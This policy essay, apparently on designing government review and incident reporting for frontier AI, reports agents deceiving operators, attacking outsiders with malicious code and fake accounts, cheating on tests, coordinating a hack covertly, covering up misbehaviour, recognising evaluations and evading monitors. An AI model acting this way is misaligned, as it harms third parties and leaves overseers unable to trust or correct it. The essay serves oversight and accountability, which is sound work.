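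Export controls were also an awkward tool for this purpose. They restrict who may receive a technology, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it had to carry out a general recall. The government had not disclosed the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, so outside lawyers had to rely on Anthropic's description.

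Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added capability if Anthropic's comparisons are right. A public scale like this would make decisions easier to predict, but the companies writing it would have an interest in making it lenient.

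### A voluntary process with vetoes

The government has reviewed more models since then. It restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the model's debut on July 9. Later that month, Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part.

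The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force, started work in October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compared the process to "a secret regulatory regime". He didn't name the models or give the reasons, so readers can't judge whether the decisions were sound.

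VandeHei also described a case where early access seems to have helped. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA issued a public warning and told organizations how to move to stronger encryption. The companies might have kept this evidence to themselves if they had expected the government to punish them for it.

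Together, these reports describe something close to approval in practice, although the order states that it authorizes no license. A developer can legally decline a review, but it has known since June that the government can take a model off the market within a day, so declining is risky. The government gets evidence this way, but researchers, customers and competing developers get very little. They don't know how many models the government has reviewed or rejected.

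Approval doesn't require this kind of secrecy. The FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, with trade secrets removed, and in 2025 it began publishing many of its rejection letters too. An AI regulator could at least publish the number of models it reviewed, the kinds of risk it tested for and the general reason for each refusal.

### The case for and against a legal requirement

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2024 that the FDA's approval power matters partly because it produces information. Without that power, doctors would not know much of what they now know about drugs, because nobody besides the drug companies has both the money and the motive to run the trials. The agency has the most leverage before a product goes on sale, when the company still needs its approval. This argument fits frontier AI well, because developers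 hold most of the evidence about their models. The record of late confirmatory trials also supports the argument.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, has long criticized FDA approval for keeping useful drugs from patients, and its technology scholars oppose licensing AI for related reasons. They argue that regulators tend to be too cautious because the public notices when they approve something harmful but rarely notices the people who would have benefited from a product they delayed. Large companies can afford the tests and the lawyers, while smaller ones may give up, like the company facing the 99.9 percent standard. Supporters of this view prefer to rely on liability and existing laws, which deal with harms that have occurred.

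Events in 2026 support some of these objections. Large companies saw the review framework when most others could not, and the June restriction kept security staff from using a model that could have helped them find flaws. White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. But liability works poorly for harms too large for any company to pay for, and it gives regulators no evidence until something goes wrong.

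Some developers now want an approval requirement themselves. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules that include evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Even while protesting against the June directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on December 2 (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Their support doesn't settle the argument, because established companies could gain from rules that keep competitors out.

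A statute could address some of Cato's concerns by setting a deadline for review. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell its product unless the FDA objected within 60 days. That protected companies from indefinite delay, but it pressured reviewers to decide before they had enough evidence. Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. A law for frontier models would have to let a reviewer restart the deadline when important tests are missing, and require the reviewer to tell the developer which ones.

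## Designing reporting duties for frontier AI

Some failures appear only once people are using a model, so a regulator would need incident reports even if every release required its approval. Whoever writes the reporting duty has to decide which events trigger a report, how to measure a model's use, who looks for incidents, who sees the reports, and what happens to a developer that files one. A poor choice on any of these can give developers a reason to look less hard for problems.

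### Which events trigger a report

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm but called it a serious incident.

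A reporting rule based on harm would miss such an event. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that the EU AI Act and the OECD define incidents by harm that has already happened. The public AI Incident Database and a 2025 proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also include near misses. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

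A regulator could instead base the trigger on what the model did. A developer would have to report whenever an AI agent did one of these things without permission:

- entered a computer system or account outside its task
- attacked or deceived people outside its task
- disabled or evaded monitoring
- copied model weights

The developer would also report any serious crime that someone committed with the model's help. The duty would cover tests and internal use, because both the AISI incident and the Hugging Face hack happened during tests.

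Developers could avoid reporting by giving their agents such broad permissions that almost nothing the agents did would be unauthorized. To prevent this, the law could require developers to record an agent's permissions before each task begins. Developers would have to report an agent's attack on an outsider who hadn't agreed to a test, whatever the agent's permissions were.

This trigger could produce many reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, documented 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their tasks, deceived their operators or both, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running. On the hardest test tasks, 16 percent of successful runs involved cheating.

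Developers could report serious events individually and give only quarterly totals for the rest. They would be tempted to classify a serious event as minor, so the law should define which events are serious. An event could count as serious if it caused serious harm, or would have if one more safeguard had failed.

### What could stand in for miles

Incident counts need a measure of use, just as crash counts do, but AI has no obvious equivalent of miles driven.

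| Measure | Where it works best | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Chatbots that answer single questions | One query may ask for a recipe, while another starts a task that runs all day |
| Agent hours | Agents that work for long periods | A faster model does more per hour, so its hourly incident rate can rise even if it fails no more often per task |
| Tasks, by risk category | Models that do similar work | A developer that splits each task into ten smaller ones cuts its incident rate by 90 percent |
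| Share of traffic monitored | Judging how many incidents the developer could have seen | It doesn't measure how much people used the model or how well the monitoring worked |

A regulator could collect data on how many hours AI agents run and how many tasks they do in each risk category, along with the share of each category that the developer monitored. A developer could still lower its incident rate by adding harmless work, much as a robotaxi company could by driving on easy roads. The categories should therefore depend on facts recorded in the developer's logs, such as whether the agent could reach the open internet or use passwords.

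An incident count is easier to interpret alongside the number of records searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from unrelated work, and found no others of similar or worse severity.

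Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is about 0.008 per million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but the models did not become that much safer between the two searches. Most of the added transcripts probably came from work in which the model had little chance of doing the same thing. A better denominator would be the number of cybersecurity tests in which the model actually had internet access.

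Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the total number of test runs, so readers can calculate how often the problem occurred. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 11 to 35 percent. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

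### Who looks for incidents

Developers can search their own logs with automated monitors, often other AI models that review what an agent did. A developer that monitors more traffic finds more incidents, which is the same problem that telemetry creates in cars.

Suppose developers G and H each run agents for 10 million hours in a quarter. G's agents cause half as many incidents as H's, but G monitors far more of its agents' hours than H does. Both developers' monitors catch 80 percent of the incidents in the hours they cover.

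| | Developer G | Developer H |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours | 10 million | 10 million |
| Actual incidents | 50 | 100 |
| Share of hours monitored | 90% | 20% |
| Incidents found and reported | 36 | 16 |
| Reported incidents per million agent hours | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Reported incidents per million monitored hours | 4 | 8 |

G looks more than twice as dangerous as H if readers divide by all agent hours. Dividing by monitored hours reverses the ranking and shows correctly that H's agents fail twice as often. The regulator can also estimate the total number of incidents:

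estimated incidents = reported incidents ÷ (share monitored × share caught)

For G this gives 36 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8) = 50, and for H it gives 16 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 100. If H started monitoring 90 percent of its hours, its reports would rise from 16 to 72 without any change in its agents. If the form included coverage, the regulator would know that the increase came from the added monitoring.

The correction works only if the monitored hours resemble the unmonitored ones. H could monitor only its safest work, where incidents are, say, a quarter as common as average. It would then report four incidents, or two per million monitored hours, and look better than G again. To prevent this, developers could report coverage separately for each risk category and choose the monitored hours within each category at random.

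The regulator also needs to know how many incidents a monitor misses. AISI tested one of its monitors on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. A developer could plant 100 staged incidents in its logs. If the monitor caught 80, its true detection rate for incidents of that kind would probably be between 71 and 87 percent.

Staged incidents show less about an agent that tries to avoid detection. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found several new vulnerabilities. Outside tests like this could supplement staged incidents.

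People also find incidents that monitors miss. Yan and colleagues (2025, cited in Sidhu and colleagues) found that people reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The share may differ for misbehaving agents, but a report should identify who first noticed the incident. If outsiders find most of a developer's serious incidents, its monitoring is probably weak.

Reporting coverage makes the comparison fairer, but H could still choose to monitor only 20 percent of its hours. A law could set minimum coverage for the riskiest categories. Monitoring customers' conversations intrudes on their privacy, so the minimum could be higher for internal use, where the developer is monitoring its own agents.

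### Who sees the report

The regulator could receive the full report, and the public a shorter version with the main facts. A technical annex containing prompts and attack code would go only to the regulator and to developers that need it to fix their own models, since several models may share a weakness. After AISI's incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test and found similar problems in models from other companies (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

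Developers would probably put too much in the annex, as Tesla does when it redacts its crash narratives. The law could list which fields are always public. Redactions in other fields could expire after 90 days unless the developer persuades the regulator that publication would still help attackers.

### What happens after a report

A regulator could encourage honest reporting by promising not to fine developers for incidents they report on time and fix, while heavily fining those that hide incidents. As with aviation's safe harbor, this protection would not cover deliberate violations. It would also end if the same fault returned, to stop developers from reporting faults without fixing them. The regulator could still restrict the model, and victims could still sue.

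The most serious incidents also need an investigation. METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations, or at least review them, to try to find out what "motives" led to the behavior and how training produced them. Developers might understate an incident to avoid an investigation, so the regulator should decide which incidents qualify.

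### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Reports of misuse need their own category because the number of misuse incidents, unlike the number of robotaxi crashes, depends partly on how many attackers choose a particular model. A rise may mean that more attackers are using the model rather than that it has become less safe.

A regulator would also learn little about rare catastrophes from counting past events, and would learn more from near misses. If a developer's agents completed 300 million tasks without a catastrophe, the calculation used for crash-free miles would put the upper limit on the rate at one per 100 million tasks. If the developer planned a billion tasks for the next year, it could not rule out ten catastrophes. Even that limit assumes that the tasks are independent, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents used a shared message board to coordinate the Hugging Face attack.

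Developers update their models often, and a version that people use for only three weeks may produce too little data to measure its failure rate. Each report should identify the exact version, its safeguards and the tools it could use.

AI models also differ in that they can learn to recognize tests without their developers intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to program its diesel cars to recognize emissions tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 frequently considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes any good results from such evaluations weaker evidence of safety.

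Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these numbers in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post that criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how far this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

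A model that suspects a test may also behave worse. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated AISI's test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer should therefore not be able to leave an incident out of its reports on the grounds that the model thought it was in a test.

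Monitoring may also become less reliable over time. AISI found that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, and METR has warned that models are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. A developer that keeps monitoring 90 percent of its traffic could catch fewer incidents each year, so it would need to remeasure its detection rate for every new model.

### Outside evaluators

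The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the tension that Lin and colleagues describe between an evaluator's access and its independence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. The three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

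The agreement with OpenAI limited what the team could investigate, and nearly all the team's data came from July 7 to 13. OpenAI has since said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after July 13. Redwood Research notes that these events were outside the investigation's scope. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't show how the problem began.

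Platformer pointed out that OpenAI did not have to give outsiders any access. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a LessWrong post reporting the findings, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets, and suggested making it compulsory above a set level of severity. A law could require this access and let the investigators choose which dates and logs they examine.

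Outside evaluators can help even before they see any evidence. Anthropic found its fourth incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and so learned that its first search had been incomplete.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff can fill gaps that a short outside investigation leaves, but only if they know what they may safely share. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a program manager.

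OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

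The researchers gave a different account, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it.
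- Balesni said that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their joint letter said that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

In the letter, the three also denied having leaked to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see. METR still published its test of OpenAI's monitoring two weeks later, though it may have done the testing before the dismissals.

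The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details of a personnel investigation, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. But whichever account is right, the dispute could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because they can't tell which conversations might get them fired. California's AI law might not help them, since it protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and METR is not one of them.

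A developer and its evaluator could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing which staff may share which information. If the developer dismissed one of those people during an investigation, a reporting duty could require it to give the regulator its reasons within a few days. The regulator could then check whether the person had broken a genuine confidentiality rule, without making personnel records public.

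### What existing proposals include

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 suggest what an incident report should contain. Sidhu and colleagues compare three:

- The OECD's 2025 framework has 29 criteria. They include how autonomous the system was, which groups it affected, and whether it caused the harm directly or only contributed to it.
- CSET's proposal covers the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the context. It also covers whether anyone can repair the harm.
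- The European Commission's template has separate dates for the start, detection and end of an incident. A developer can give a likely cause first and leave the definitive one for the final report.

Sidhu and colleagues also drafted their own template. A developer marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, and describes the system's behavior separately from its possible causes. These features make sense in a first report, when the facts are often unclear. But the form for initial and follow-up reports has no field for how much people used the system, how much of that use the developer monitored, or who detected the incident, so a regulator could not use it to correct the comparison between G and H.

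Public databases have a similar gap. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that only seven submitters had reported more than 70 percent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. A change in the database's totals could therefore reflect how much time a few people spent looking for cases.

Staff and members of the public need different reporting forms. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compares forms by features such as whether people can report anonymously and how many fields they have to complete. A user who notices a dangerous failure won't know the model's monitoring coverage, so they need a short form that the regulator can forward to the developer.

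### A draft form for developers

The form below combines fields from these proposals with fields for the missing data on use and monitoring. A developer would file it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a serious incident had occurred. The developer would mark uncertain answers as estimated or unknown and update them later.

| Field | What the developer enters | Public? |
|---|---|---|
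| Report | Incident number; initial, follow-up or final | Yes |
| Event | The trigger that applied and what the model did | Summary |
| Setting | Test, internal use or public use; the model's permissions and tools | Yes, without security details |
| Version | Model, safeguards and date of the last change to either | Yes |
| Dates | Start, detection and end | Yes |
| Detection | Who or what noticed the incident first | Yes |
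| Harm | Actual harm, and likely harm if one more safeguard had failed | Yes |
| Use | Agent hours and tasks for this version in the same risk category | Yes |
| Monitoring | Share of that use monitored; share of planted incidents caught | Yes, rounded |
| Search | Logs searched for similar events, and the number found | Yes |
| Test recognition | Any sign that the model thought it was in a test or simulation | Yes |
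| Cause and fix | Suspected cause, changes made and evidence that they work | After the fix |
| Annex | Prompts, attack code and full logs | No |
| Signature | The senior executive responsible | Yes |

The first example is a hypothetical incident inside developer G. A coding agent finds a password in a log file and uses it to open an employee's cloud account in search of a faster computer. The monitor stops it after four minutes, before it copies anything. The account contains customer data, so the event is a serious near miss.

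California's law probably would not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive anyone. On the draft form, G reports that it monitored 90 percent of similar work and that its monitor caught 80 of 100 planted incidents. G then searches three months of logs and finds two more cases, both in unmonitored hours. Its count rises from one to three, but the form's search field shows that the increase came from the log search.

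This case also shows a weakness in the form. If G never told the agent whether it could use passwords it found, G could argue that the agent had not acted without permission. The form's instructions would need to state that silence is not permission to enter an account outside the task.

In a second hypothetical incident, a criminal group uses 40 accounts over six weeks to build tools for breaking into hospital booking systems. Each request looks like ordinary security work, so the monitor flags none of them. The attack disrupts appointments for a day, and a hospital's security company traces the tools to the model. The developer had updated the model twice during those six weeks.

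It is unclear whether this campaign counts as one incident or 40. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem in the field. The regulator could count a campaign by one group as a single incident but require the developer to list the accounts, victims and model versions involved. It should not calculate a failure rate from agent hours, because the criminals chose when and how often to attack.

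The monitoring and detection fields are more useful in this case. The developer monitored all the traffic and had caught most of its planted incidents, yet an outsider discovered the attack. The planted incidents were all confined to a single account, so they never tested whether the monitor could connect requests from several accounts. The regulator could warn other developers about this gap and have them add attacks spread across many accounts to their tests.
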